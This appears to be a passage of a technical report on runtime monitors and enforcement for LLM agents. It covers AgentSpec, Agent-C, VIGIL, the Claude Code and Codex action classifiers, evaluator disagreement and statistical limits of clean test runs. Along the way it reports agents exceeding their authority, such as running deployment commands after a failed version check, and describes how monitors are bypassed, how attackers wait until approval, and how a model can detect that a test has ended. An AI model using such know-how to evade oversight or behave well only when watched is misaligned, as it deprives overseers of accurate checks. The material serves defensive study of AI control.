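The conditions are short programs that can read the user's request and the run so far. The response here is to ask the user whether to proceed. AgentSpec has three other built-in responses. `stop` ends the task, `invoke_action` runs an action chosen in advance, and `llm_self_examine` tells the model which rule it was about to break and has it plan a correction.

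Wang and colleagues tested the system in three settings. For the coding tests, they used 750 risky instructions from the RedCode-Exec benchmark and wrote 25 rules by hand from its descriptions of the risks. The agent tried to run code in 422 cases, and the rules flagged 333 of them, or 79%. The researchers, acting as the user, then allowed 58 of the flagged cases as harmless.

The paper's claim of intercepting over 90% matches these counts only after excluding the two categories in which the agent's code didn't contain the flaw the instruction had asked for. Excluding them is reasonable, but 58 of the 333 flagged programs were harmless, which also suggests that the rules were too broad. The coding tests included no ordinary tasks, so they don't show how often the rules would interrupt normal programming.

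The household-robot tests did include safe tasks. Without AgentSpec, the robot carried out up to 79% of the hazardous instructions in a category, such as pouring water onto a laptop. With 12 handwritten rules covering 250 risky cases, it carried out none, and its success on safe tasks fell from 58.6% to 54.3%. That is a small reduction in exchange for preventing fires and electric shocks, although the people who wrote the rules again knew which hazards the test contained.

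For driving, AgentSpec enforced rules from an earlier project, FixDrive, and was tested on that project's eight scenarios. Every run complied with the encoded traffic laws. The rules change how the car drives instead of refusing an action. For example, one rule sets safe distances for following, yielding and overtaking when a vehicle is within 10 metres. Some scenarios required the car to get past an obstacle and finish its journey, so it would fail if it only stopped. The paper gives no results for ordinary journeys.

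A language model, OpenAI o1, also wrote rules for each setting, and the responses it chose were sometimes crude. Its collision rule made the car stop suddenly for any obstacle within five metres, and one of its robot rules banned all pouring, even to water a plant. Its driving rules prevented violations in five of the eight scenarios, and its coding rules caught 87% of the risky code in cases it had not been shown. The robot result is unclear. The paper reports that the rules caught 95.56% of risky cases, but it also gives 95.56% as their precision and 70.96% as their recall, and recall is the share of risky cases caught.

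### Agent-C

AgentSpec responds after the model has proposed an action. Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, check the call while the model is still generating it. Their system, Agent-C, has rules such as "before opening an order's details, the agent must have looked up the customer, and the order must belong to that customer". With a model whose internal probabilities are accessible, it works as follows:

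1. The model generates a tool's name and then its arguments.
2. Agent-C adds the proposed call to the trace and looks up any facts that the rules need, such as the order's owner.
3. Z3 determines whether any continuation of that trace could satisfy all the rules.
4. If one could, the call goes to the executor. Otherwise, Agent-C discards the text back to the tool's name and has the model generate another call.
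5. If the allowed attempts run out, the agent receives an error message instead of a result.

The model can still produce a forbidden call as text, but the call never reaches the executor. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic don't give outsiders all their models' token probabilities, so with those models Agent-C has to request a whole new reply each time the model produces a forbidden call. On retail tasks with the small model Qwen3-8B, this cruder method lowered the completion rate from 42.1% to 36.5%.

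Agent-C treats duties differently from prohibitions. If a rule requires the agent to close every file it opens, opening a file passes the check because closing it is still possible. If the model then tries to finish with the file open, Agent-C ends the run with an error instead of making the model close it. The proof that whole runs comply with the rules covers only runs that end without this error.

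Kamath and colleagues tested Agent-C on the retail and airline tasks of τ-bench. The table shows percentages for each model without protection and with Agent-C.

| Model and tasks | Runs that obeyed the rules | Tasks completed within the rules |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, retail | 93.0 → 100 | 76.5 → 80.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, airline | 70.0 → 100 | 42.0 → 43.5 |
| GPT-5, retail | 91.9 → 100 | 71.0 → 73.6 |
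| GPT-5, airline | 71.3 → 100 | 38.0 → 42.8 |
| Qwen3-32B, retail | 37.7 → 100 | 25.5 → 53.3 |
| Qwen3-32B, airline | 35.3 → 100 | 17.3 → 35.8 |

The Agent-C evaluation also includes 17 tasks for each business in which the customer tries to get something forbidden. In the retail set, Claude Sonnet 4.5 without protection completed the harmful request 29.4% of the time. With Agent-C, no model completed any of the harmful requests.

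As with Soteria's perfect score, the 100% refers to the formulas that the system itself enforces, here the researchers' own version of the τ-bench policies. At least one published formula is looser than the policy it represents. The store's policy requires a refund to go to the original payment method or an existing gift card, but the formula accepts the original method or any payment identifier containing the text `gift_card`. A refund to a stranger's gift card would satisfy the formula and break the policy, unless the refund tool or another rule caught it.

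Like Soteria's, the completion figures are easy to misread. They count a task only if the agent obeyed the rules throughout, so the increases don't show whether agents finished more tasks overall.

With Qwen3-32B, AgentSpec completed more of the airline tasks than Agent-C (38.7% against 35.8%), but only 79.3% of AgentSpec's runs complied. Kamath's team wrote the AgentSpec rules for this comparison, and people who knew AgentSpec better might have written rules that raised its compliance. On ordinary tasks with the same model, runs took 44% longer with Agent-C than without protection.

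### Should some rules stay breakable?

Soundness requires that no violation takes effect. Research on norms in multi-agent systems, or rules for groups of software agents, treats preventing violations as one option. Andrew Jones and Marek Sergot (1993) called this *regimentation*, which means building a system so that its members can't break the rule. The alternative is to let them break it, detect the violation and impose a sanction. For example, a railway can install barriers that open only for a ticket, or leave its platforms open and fine passengers who travel without one.

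Cristiano Castelfranchi, Frank Dignum and colleagues (1999) argued that agents should sometimes be able to break a norm deliberately. The case for this is strong when rules are imperfect, because rule writers can't foresee every situation and two rules may conflict, as the office rule does with a duty to answer every client. On a platform with no barrier, a passenger can run after a lost child and explain afterwards to an inspector, who can consider facts that a barrier couldn't check.

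Sanctions work less well on a language model than on a passenger. A fine deters someone who wants to keep their money, but an agent mid-run has nothing comparable to lose, and it may be under the control of planted instructions. The company can withdraw a tool, require approval for later actions, replace the model or claim damages from its supplier. These measures may prevent the next violation, but they don't undo the disclosure of the merger plan.

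The argument for letting an agent break a rule is strongest when the company can undo the effects. Suppose a coding agent works on a separate copy of a project and has been told not to edit files outside its task. Occasionally, the right fix requires editing one of those files. Blocking the edit prevents the fix, but allowing and recording it lets a reviewer keep or discard the change before it reaches the real project.

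Correcting violations afterwards also suits vague rules such as "be considerate to clients", because no program can check them reliably. The company could let ordinary messages go out, review a sample and apologise when necessary. It would still need to prevent violations of the precise rules, such as the one about confidential files.

Kaptein and colleagues also accept some violations. They propose maximizing the useful work a company's agents do while keeping the expected number of violating tasks below a limit B. If B is 0.1, the company accepts an average of 0.1 violating tasks among those running at any moment. This avoids blocking everything, but a plain count treats a rude email and a leaked merger plan alike. Kaptein and colleagues say that adding a cost for each kind of violation is easy. Estimating the cost and probability of a rare leak would be much harder.

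Emergencies are the most persuasive reason for an exception, and attackers can exploit it. The security agent that Nikolaou and colleagues simulated, for example, might really need to disconnect a computer before anyone can approve it. But if the agent may skip approval whenever it is told that time is short, anyone who can send it a message can switch off the rule. Many hospitals handle a similar problem by letting staff override access restrictions on patient records in an emergency, then reviewing each override. A company could let its security staff override an agent's rules in the same way, provided that they use their own credentials and a channel the agent can't write to.

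## Measuring how often a monitor is wrong

Every response to an attempted violation begins with the monitor's verdict, but the monitor sometimes misses a violation or flags an action that the rule allows. A company that relies on a monitor needs to know how often it makes each error.

### Wrong facts and wrong guesses

If the office monitor lets the merger plan out because the file had no label, adding the label prevents a repeat. A company without labels might instead use a language model to read each file and decide whether it is confidential. If the model misjudges the merger plan, there is no faulty entry to correct, because its judgments are estimates and some will always be wrong.

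Missing facts can cause most of a monitor's false alarms. The system in *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) checks agents against promises registered in advance, and raised false alarms in 22 test runs. In 15 of them, the user had approved the recipient only in free text, which the system did not use for its list of allowed recipients. The other 7 came from ambiguous policies, such as an airline policy that did not specify what happens to a booking's checked bags when the passenger moves to a cheaper cabin.

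Many monitors combine an exact rule engine with a model that supplies the facts. The engine reasons correctly from the facts it receives, but if the model gets those facts wrong, the engine's decisions can be wrong too. Suppose a rule forbids the agent from sending outside emails after it reads a confidential file. If the model overlooks 5% of confidential files, the engine will allow outside emails after the agent reads one of those files, even if the engine has been proved correct.

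The rule can also magnify those errors. The office monitor moves to *exposed* after one confidential read and stays there. If the model wrongly marks 1% of ordinary files as confidential, and its mistakes are independent, an agent that reads 40 ordinary files has a 33% chance (1 − 0.99⁴⁰) of losing access to outside email for the rest of the run. Under other rules, such as the airline rule about checked bags, an overlooked fact causes a refusal instead.

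### Recall, precision and false alarms

Three measures describe these errors:

- *Recall* is the share of violations that the monitor flags.
- *Precision* is the share of flagged actions that are violations.
- The *false-alarm rate* is the share of compliant actions that the monitor flags.

Suppose agents take 100,000 actions, of which 100 are violations. The monitor has a recall of 95.8% and an assumed false-alarm rate of 1%.

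| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations | 96 | 4 | 100 |
| Compliant actions | 999 | 98,901 | 99,900 |
| Total | 1,095 | 98,905 | 100,000 |

The monitor catches nearly every violation, but its precision is only about 9%. It wrongly flags just 1% of compliant actions, but there are so many compliant actions that the false alarms far outnumber the 96 violations it catches. At two minutes per alert, a person would need over 36 hours to review them all and would spend most of that time on harmless actions.

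In general, if p is the share of actions that are violations (the *base rate*), r the recall and f the false-alarm rate:

precision = pr / (pr + (1 − p)f)

Low precision can also weaken security. *Same Operation, Different Permission* (2026) warns that users frustrated by repeated false refusals may switch the check off or grant the agent broader permissions. For a similar reason, OpenAI accepted slightly lower recall to get higher precision in its automatic code reviewer.

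### How VIGIL checks a run

The 95.8% comes from Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *VIGIL*, who built a monitor for the rules in agents' skill files. It has four steps:

1. VIGIL converts each tool call into an event with an action, named arguments, a success or error status and a limited record of the output.
2. Claude Opus 4.6 receives the skill's written rules and the vocabulary of the run, meaning the actions, argument names and values that have appeared in it. It drafts formal rules in that vocabulary, and ordinary code rejects any clause that doesn't fit.
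3. The solver Z3 checks whether the recorded events are consistent with each rule.
4. If they aren't, VIGIL identifies the event responsible, and the agent's runtime can block the call.

One rule requires an agent to validate certain intermediate results before using them. For every event e that uses such a result x, there must be an earlier event that validates the same x:

uses(e, x) ⇒ validates(e′, x) for some e′ before e

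In a task with dashcam video, the agent estimated the camera's motion and used the estimate to mark moving objects. It then validated the marks but never the estimate. Each call was acceptable by itself, so checking each call separately would have found nothing.

Z3's answers are exact, but a model drafts the rules, so translation errors carry over into the verdict. That model also receives text samples from the run, some of which an attacker may have written. Li, Chen and colleagues report no test of whether such text can distort the rules.

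### VIGIL's results on labelled runs

The main test used 152 runs, 72 with violations and 80 without. The runs came from SkillsBench and Skill-Inject, a benchmark of attacks hidden in skill files. A language model searched the SkillsBench runs for likely violations, and people then inspected and labelled them.

| System | Violations caught, of 72 | False alarms, of 80 | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
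| VIGIL | 69 | 8 | 95.8% | 89.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 judging the whole run | 48 | 5 | 66.7% | 90.6% |
| Progent, which limits tool permissions | 40 | 47 | 55.6% | 46.0% |
| AgentSpec | 34 | 12 | 47.2% | 73.9% |

The measured false-alarm rate is exactly 10%, although the paper's abstract puts it below 10%. The measurement used only 80 compliant runs, so the true rate could plausibly be between about 5% and 19%.

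VIGIL's advantage in recall is large, but the comparison may be unfair to AgentSpec. Li, Chen and colleagues encoded AgentSpec's rules without a memory of earlier events, although its developers allow conditions that depend on them. VIGIL and the Opus judge performed almost equally on AgentDojo, where single actions reveal most violations. VIGIL caught 298 violations with 35 false alarms, and the Opus judge caught 297 with 34.

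The test was also easier because the team discarded runs where the specification was ambiguous or the trace lacked the evidence to judge whether the run met it. A deployed monitor has to give a verdict on those runs too.

The paper describes one missed violation and one false alarm. In the missed violation, the agent ran a script called `secure_archive.py`, which wrote an unencrypted archive and immediately deleted the original file. The policy required an integrity check between these steps, but both happened inside the script, so neither appeared as an event. In the false alarm, the skill restricted *bulk* changes to a calendar, but the drafted rule omitted the word "bulk", so VIGIL flagged an agent that moved one appointment.

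The monitor's accuracy depends heavily on the facts in the events. In another experiment, the team removed commands' arguments from the events but kept the solver. Recall fell from 95.8% to 63.9%, and the false-alarm rate rose from 10.0% to 16.2%.

### Real skills and rarer violations

Li, Chen and colleagues then ran VIGIL on 216 executions of skills from sources including NVIDIA, Databricks and Anthropic. They replaced outside command-line tools with stand-ins that only logged the calls. VIGIL raised 44 alerts, and the team confirmed 34 as violations, a precision of 77%. They don't report how many violations VIGIL missed in the other 172 executions, so this study can't establish recall.

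In one confirmed case, a Databricks skill required the agent to stop if its command-line tool was older than version 0.292.0. The version check did not confirm a suitable version, but the agent ran the deployment commands anyway. In other cases, the skill documents themselves had gaps. NVIDIA's skill did not limit retries, and an agent kept resubmitting failed jobs to expensive processors. NVIDIA acknowledged the problem.

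VIGIL had 89.6% precision on a set of labelled runs, 47% of which contained violations. A company can't expect the same precision in its own deployment, because precision depends on how common violations are. The table applies the formula with recall fixed at 95.8%.

| Share of runs with violations | Precision at 10% false alarms | At 1% | At 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 47% (the labelled runs) | 90% | 99% | 99.9% |
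| 1% | 9% | 49% | 91% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 9% | 49% |

If one run in a hundred contained a violation, about ten of every eleven alerts would be false at VIGIL's measured false-alarm rate. This calculation holds recall and the false-alarm rate fixed as the base rate changes, but both could differ in practice if the company's violations are subtler or its ordinary work is more varied.

Benchmarks are also a poor guide to the base rate of violations. *DelegationBench* (2026) cites a test in which agents exceeded their authority in 10.5% to 26.6% of runs. The test's designers built the tasks from 44 real cases of agents exceeding their authority, so ordinary office work should produce fewer violations.

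### When evaluators disagree

All these measures assume that someone knows which runs broke the rules. Im (2026), in *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, tested that assumption on the customer-service tasks of τ²-bench. The study covers 90 airline and retail tasks, each run three times with two agent models and four safeguard settings, for 2,160 runs in total. Im compared these ways of judging a run:

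- *Native scoring* compares the final database and the actions taken with the benchmark's answer key.
- *A model judge* reads the conversation and tool calls and returns pass or fail. Im tested it with and without the airline's or shop's policy.
- *A boundary check* compares whether the task called for a change to the database with whether one happened. It uses no model.

A judge can be consistent and still be a poor measure of success. The main judge, GPT-4.1-mini, gave the same verdict twice on 98.2% of runs but agreed with native scoring on only 56.2%. It passed 929 of the 1,007 runs that native scoring marked as failures.

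Im and a colleague independently labelled 120 runs to find out which verdicts were right. They found 11 forbidden changes, such as cancelling a booking when the policy did not allow it. The table covers these 11 runs, the 53 in which the agent made a wrong decision about changing data, and the 55 in which it did everything correctly. The judges here received complete transcripts.

| Evaluator | Forbidden changes missed, of 11 | Wrong decisions caught, of 53 | Correct runs failed, of 55 |
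|---|---|---|---|
| Native scoring | 0 | 40 | 9 |
| GPT-4.1-mini, no policy | 10 | 6 | 1 |
| GPT-4.1-mini, with policy | 11 | 7 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, no policy | 6 | 34 | 11 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, with policy | 0 | 51 | 40 |
| Boundary check | 0 | 24 | 2 |

The weaker judge missed nearly every forbidden change, perhaps because a polite conversation looks successful. When given the policy, the stronger judge caught every forbidden change but also marked 73% of the correct runs as failures. A company that measured only one type of error might think either judge worked well.

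The boundary check's perfect score on forbidden changes is less impressive than it seems, because Im counted a change as forbidden only if the answer key expected no change, which is exactly what the boundary check tests. The check also missed 29 of the 53 wrong decisions. In 25 of those 29, the agent was supposed to make a change and did, but its content or timing was wrong.

A live monitor runs without known correct answers to check it against. Im suggests deciding in advance whether each type of request should lead to a change. That would work for a question about opening hours, but whether an airline should cancel a booking depends on facts such as when the customer made the booking. For requests like that, the company needs a rule that checks the booking.

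No evaluator agreed with the human labels on policy compliance more often than a rule that called every run compliant, which would have agreed 68.8% of the time. The two annotators agreed with each other on only 65% of runs at first, and on 74% after discussing the criteria.

### A check that lost its evidence

Im also used GPT-4.1-mini as a safeguard that reviewed each database change before it took effect. Without the safeguard, agents made forbidden changes in 19.3% of airline runs and 0.8% of retail runs. A monitor with VIGIL's error rates would have a precision of about 70% on the airline tasks and 7% on the retail tasks.

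The safeguard did not significantly reduce forbidden changes, and in some retail runs it blocked legitimate ones. Its reviewing model received a shortened conversation with at most 800 characters of each message. In one run, the customer wanted to modify an order, which the shop allows while the order is pending. The word "pending" was at character 950 of a tool result, so the model never received it and rejected the change five times. In another run, the shortening removed the messages in which the customer had proved their identity.

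Among retail tool results, 59.4% exceeded the limit, compared with 27.5% of airline results. Im traced the fault in only a few runs, so it is unknown how much of the overall result the fault explains. A better reviewing model would not have fixed these two cases, because its input lacked the evidence.

### Error rates from developers

Anthropic and OpenAI have published test results for models that approve or block their coding agents' actions. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a classifier in which a quick first stage blocks anything doubtful and a slower second stage reconsiders what the first one flagged. The first stage flagged 8.5% of harmless calls in a sample of 10,000 from employees' real work. The second stage reduced this to 0.4%, but misses rose from 6.6% to 17% on 52 real actions in which the agent had gone beyond its instructions.

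In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but misclassified the action as approved by the user. For example, a user might ask the agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) without authorising it to overwrite the project's history.

On the 100,000 actions in the earlier example, this classifier would block about 83 of the 100 violations and about 400 harmless actions, for a precision of 17%. The classifier's error rates are for single actions, while VIGIL's are for whole runs. An agent that took 200 harmless actions would have a 55% chance of at least one false refusal if the errors were independent. To limit the disruption from false refusals, Anthropic lets the agent try another approach, and it involves a person after three refusals in a row or 20 in total.

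*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes OpenAI's equivalent for Codex, which reviews only actions that would leave the sandbox. It approved 99.1% of those actions in a sample of internal use. Some of the refusals were presumably right, so the remaining 0.9% isn't a false-alarm rate.

| System | Test | Share caught |
|---|---|---|
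| Claude Code | 52 real actions beyond the user's instructions | 83% |
| Claude Code | 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data | 94.3% |
| Codex | Artificial actions beyond the user's instructions | 90.3% |
| Codex | Artificial attacks through planted instructions | 99.3% |
| Codex | Hard cases from MonitoringBench | 96.1% |

The tests differ too much to rank the two products. The 99.3% covers attacks that run outside code, expose secrets or upload data, and it drops to 90.2% when deletions and tampering are included. In the last test, refusing any action in a run counts as a success, even if the refused action was harmless. Trębacz and colleagues don't expect this kind of system to provide deterministic guarantees.

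Outside testers have obtained much worse results. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026) cites a test of Claude Code's auto mode in which the miss rate was as high as 81% and 36.8% of actions fell outside the classifier's scope. A developer's recall figure covers only the actions that its classifier receives, so actions that bypass the classifier can make the whole system much less reliable.

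For many companies, the alternative to an automated monitor is a person clicking "approve". Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, each of whom received one clearly dangerous request among ordinary ones. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, and the classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers had no real project to protect, so they may have been less careful than employees would be. That doesn't as easily explain why their refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 requests.

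### Testing a monitor before relying on it

Violations are usually too rare for a company to estimate recall by reviewing ordinary actions. In the earlier example, the monitor missed 4 violations among 98,905 unflagged actions, so a random sample of 500 unflagged actions would almost certainly contain none of them. The company therefore has to plant violations, using harmless files and addresses that it controls.

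For the office rule, the testers could place a fake merger plan among the files and have a scripted agent read it and email a test client. They should repeat this through the shell, with an unlabelled copy, and with an innocently named attachment. Each test should check whether the email arrived as well as what the monitor recorded, so that it also tests the executor.

Measuring the false-alarm rate requires compliant cases that closely resemble violations. *Same Operation, Different Permission* keeps the action the same and changes only the permission, as when a customer-service agent issues the same refund before and after someone revokes its authority. The two office runs from the first section make a similar pair. A test that moved one appointment would have shown that VIGIL's calendar rule was missing the word "bulk".

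These difficult cases will produce more false alarms than ordinary work, so the company also needs a sample of real actions. It can review a larger share of the suspicious ones, as long as it corrects for this afterwards. *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026) uses this method to test a classifier of security rules. Two people labelled 60 items from each of three groups, and each item represented 2.4 to 63 items in the full collection, depending on its group's size. Ambiguous items should stay in the sample under a separate label, because discarding them makes the monitor look better than it is.

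Some of the tests must stay hidden from whoever improves the monitor. If a model translates the rules, the company should also set aside whole rules, to test the translation on rules nobody has tuned it for. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, gave Anthropic some of its successful attacks on auto mode and kept others back. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier, it caught about half of the hidden attacks it had previously missed, but missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. Across both sets, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic warns that this isn't the miss rate on real traffic, because the attacks were designed to find weaknesses.

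The 2% shows why the company should repeat old tests after every change to the monitor. Im proposes recording new runs with each new version of an agent, applying the automatic check to the stored traces, and sending a person only the cases whose labels have changed. Old traces are enough to test a revised rule, but a new agent model needs new runs because it may choose different tools or write scripts where the old one made separate calls. The company should also retest after tool updates. If an update to the shop's order tool had added a few lines above the order status, Im's safeguard could have begun rejecting legitimate changes even though its own code was the same.

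## What the record of past runs can show

Suppose the office agent has worked for a year, and the log contains no email sent outside the company after the agent read a confidential file. An auditor might conclude that today's run complied, that the system cannot leak the merger plan, or that the agent can be trusted. Each conclusion needs different evidence, and even the first depends on whether today's run has ended.

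### Three verdicts on an unfinished run

Halfway through a run, a monitor often can't settle whether the run complies, because that depends on what the agent does next. Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart (2007), in *Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL*, therefore use three verdicts instead of two. They treat every run as endless. Let τ be the trace so far, ρ any endless continuation, and P the set of permitted runs. The verdict on τ is

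- *violated* if τρ ∉ P for every ρ,
- *satisfied for good* if τρ ∈ P for every ρ,
- *undecided* otherwise.

Here is an example of each for an office agent that runs without enforcement.

| Rule | Trace so far | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Send nothing outside after reading a confidential file | The agent read the merger plan, then emailed the client | Violated |
| Get the employee's approval, and send no email before it arrives | The approval arrived, and the agent had sent no email | Satisfied for good |
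| Send nothing outside after reading a confidential file | The agent emailed the client, then read the merger plan | Undecided |

The second rule has the same form as an example from the paper, in which a program must not start parallel tasks until it has finished initialising. Once the approval has arrived, the agent can no longer break the rule.

The office rule stays undecided as long as the agent keeps working, because it could always send something outside later. "The agent must answer this customer" is also undecided while the customer waits, but the auditor would probably want to treat the two cases differently. Later work therefore split the undecided verdict in two. *Developing Theoretical Foundations for Runtime Enforcement* (2018) describes a scheme that returns "presumably true" for a run that has not yet broken a safety property, and "presumably false" for one that has not yet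 done what a rule requires.

When the agent stops, only one continuation is left, in which nothing more happens, so the monitor can replace "undecided" with a final verdict. The auditor has to check that it really has stopped, because the run isn't over if a script the agent scheduled has yet to execute.

In the lecture notes *Runtime Verification*, Bollig (2026) proves that no later observation can change the other two verdicts. The proof assumes that the observations are correct, so if someone finds out in March that the merger plan had the wrong label in January, the company has to evaluate the January traces again.

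A monitor that follows this definition reports a violation as soon as every possible continuation of the run leads to one, which may be before the agent has done anything forbidden. For example, if the company enforces both the office rule and a duty to answer every client, the monitor reports a violation as soon as a client writes to an agent that has read the merger plan. An auditor who counted this as misconduct would be blaming the agent for a conflict between the two rules.

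### Rules that never get a verdict

A monitor can never reach a verdict on the rule "Every customer eventually gets an answer" while the agent keeps running, because whatever has happened so far, the agent could still go on to answer everyone, or a new customer could write and wait forever. Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart use the example of a rule that something must happen infinitely often. They call a trace *ugly* if no continuation of it can produce a verdict, and a rule *monitorable* if it has no ugly traces.

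Some monitorable rules aren't enforceable. "The agent must answer this customer" is monitorable because the rule is permanently satisfied once the agent sends the answer. But a monitor that can only allow or refuse actions cannot make the agent write the answer.

Monitorability is also a weaker guarantee than it sounds. Take the combined rule "answer every customer eventually, and never email the merger plan to anyone". It counts as monitorable because the agent could email the plan at any time, and the monitor would then report a violation. But the monitor can never reach a verdict on whether the agent answers every customer eventually. Whoever writes such a rule should split it and check whether each part is monitorable. It also helps to ask a tool's supplier which definition of monitorability they use, because *The Infinite, in Finite Time* (2026) distinguishes several kinds and arranges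 them in a hierarchy.

In *Ain't No Stoppin' Us Monitoring Now*, Ciccone, Dagnino and Ferrando (2022) point out that people usually discard rules that are not monitorable, although a monitor can still check some of them in part. For example, a rule might require the agent either to hand the mailbox to a colleague as its first action or to keep checking it forever. Handing it over satisfies the rule for good, but after any other first action the monitor can never reach a verdict.

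For most companies, the simplest remedy is a deadline, such as two days, because an auditor can then find each late answer in the log.

### Counting clean runs

A verdict on one run isn't enough to predict how the next one will go. If many runs have complied, statistical methods can give an upper bound on how often violations occur, as long as certain assumptions hold.

Suppose each run breaks the rule with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that n runs all comply is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

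(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 ⇒ p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.

| Clean runs | Upper bound on the violation rate | Violations to expect in a million runs at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 100 |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 10 |

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) gives the exact numbers for the first three rows as 299, 2,995 and 29,956.

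At a violation rate of 1 in 10,000, a company that runs its agents a million times a year should expect about 100 violations, and the chance of having none is practically zero. Yet a test of 300 runs would find no violations 97% of the time. The tester would then correctly conclude that the rate is below 1%, but that conclusion is also consistent with nearly a hundred times as many violations.

The bound is an upper limit, so the true rate may be lower, or even zero. It applies only to violations that the monitor detects, so if the monitor misses half of all violations, the bound on the true rate doubles. No number of clean runs can prove that the system cannot break the rule, although a single confirmed violation is enough to disprove it.

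Better tests can provide more evidence than more tests, because a clean result means more if an unsafe system would probably have failed. The company could measure how often its tests catch such a system by running them on an agent built to leak files. In one of Kaur's illustrations, a test campaign produces a failure 90% of the time with an unsafe system and 10% of the time with an acceptable one. One clean campaign then multiplies the odds that the system is acceptable by nine. With a fixed list of prompts, where an unsafe system fails on 1 in 1,000 and an acceptable one on 1 in 2,000, the same shift takes about 4,400 clean prompts.

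If a tester adapts each attempt to the result of the last, the whole campaign counts as one trial, even if it contains a hundred attempts. Kaur thinks evaluators are most likely to overstate the evidence by counting those attempts as separate trials.

### Why agent runs don't fit the formula

The 3/n bound assumes that the runs are independent and resemble the runs to come. Agents can violate both assumptions.

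All the runs use the same model, and testers often produce them from a limited number of tasks. Suppose 3,000 test runs are really 120 tasks with 25 variations each. If the agent handles one variation safely, it will probably handle the others safely too, so the 3,000 runs contain less information than they seem to. A standard correction divides n by

1 + (m − 1)ρ

where m is the number of runs per task and ρ measures how strongly their outcomes agree. With m = 25 and ρ = 0.1, the 3,000 runs are worth about 880, and the bound rises from 0.1% to 0.34%. Kaur treats this correction as a rough approximation.

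A shared cause can also defeat several safeguards at once. Suppose one model labels the files and reviews outgoing emails, and makes mistakes on 1% of each. If the mistakes were independent, both safeguards would fail in 1 case in 10,000. If the same odd phrasing in a document causes both mistakes, both safeguards fail in 1 case in 100. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar example to show that average success rates for single steps don't limit the risk of the whole sequence.

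When an agent repeatedly attempts a task with several steps, the risk depends on how much progress each failure erases. Suppose a forbidden task has four steps, each attempt at a step succeeds 1% of the time, and the agent makes 100 such attempts in total. Its chance of finishing the task is at most about one in a million if every failure sends it back to the start, but 1.8% if it keeps its progress.

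The same clean record can therefore support very different claims. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues consider an agent that failed ten out of ten times at each of four steps. This record supports 97.5% confidence that the agent's chance of completing the task is at most 1% over 169 attempts if failures erase all progress, but only over 10 attempts if they erase none. An agent with a memory or a folder it can write to is closer to the second case. Both figures also assume that the agent does no better in deployment than it did from the testers' prepared starting points, which the test doesn't check.

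#### Tasks and tools change

A clean record on one mix of tasks does not limit how often the agent could commit violations on another, unless something links the two. The office agent's 30,000 clean runs may include none in which a client asked about the merger directly. If the company adds a calendar tool, the agent could leak the plan in an invitation, which it had no way to do in the earlier runs, so the count of clean runs has to start again for anything the new tool could affect.

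Kaur compared two public test sets of harmful prompts with 9,089 real user queries. The harmful prompts resembled one another more than three times as much as they resembled the real queries. The test sets therefore don't represent ordinary use, though they may still resemble real attacks.

#### Someone may choose the inputs

A violation rate describes inputs that arrive by chance. An attacker who finds the one document in 10,000 that makes the agent leak will send that document every time.

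Attackers can also leave a system alone until its assessors approve it, a strategy Singh (2026) studies in *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries*. Until approval, the assessors observe exactly what they would without an attacker, so a longer or stricter test before then cannot reveal the attack. After approval, the expected number of extra violations grows in proportion to the number of unwatched runs. In trials on AgentDojo's banking tasks, this strategy caused about two extra violations for every four tasks after approval.

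When a live monitor kept monitoring the agent and could permanently withdraw its approval, violations fell from 12.00 to 3.81 per 24 assigned tasks, even though the attacker could see the monitor's rule and running score. The agent also carried out fewer tasks, because it stopped working once it lost its approval.

#### The agent may recognise a test

An agent could also behave well only while it is being tested. According to Singh, earlier studies had already shown that this is possible. Some examined whether models notice evaluations, and others examined "sleeper agents", which are models trained to misbehave only when a particular trigger appears.

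Singh's experiment, published in October 2026, measured how well a language model could detect when an assessment had ended. The model controlled the attacks on another agent and received messages that read "review" 80% of the time during the assessment and 20% of the time afterwards. It put the probability that the assessment was over at 0.07 during the assessment and 0.74 afterwards. When the messages were random, the figures were 0.14 and 0.49, so the model may have relied partly on how much time had passed.

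The result shows that weak clues are enough, but not how often an ordinary agent would look for them or act on them, because Singh had given this model a hostile goal. Real test environments may contain stronger clues, such as invented company names or a mailbox with only three messages. If an agent behaves better when it notices them, its clean test runs are weaker evidence about deployment than the formula suggests.

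### The enforced system and the agent

In the FORGE test with the secret merger plans, a log of executed actions would have contained no violations, because FORGE blocked all the agent's attempts to send the plans. The log would correctly describe the enforced system, which consists of the model, the monitor and the executor, but it would be misleading about the agent because it would leave out those attempts.

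The log should record blocked attempts separately from executed violations. Singh similarly records protective vetoes separately from failures in the robot experiments, and uses "fault-rate certificate" only for claims about failures.

A count of blocked attempts also needs the right denominator. Suppose two office agents work for a year under the same monitor.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
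| Runs | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Runs with a reason to email someone outside after a confidential read | 60 | 4,000 |
| Runs with a blocked attempt | 0 | 12 |
| Executed violations | 0 | 0 |

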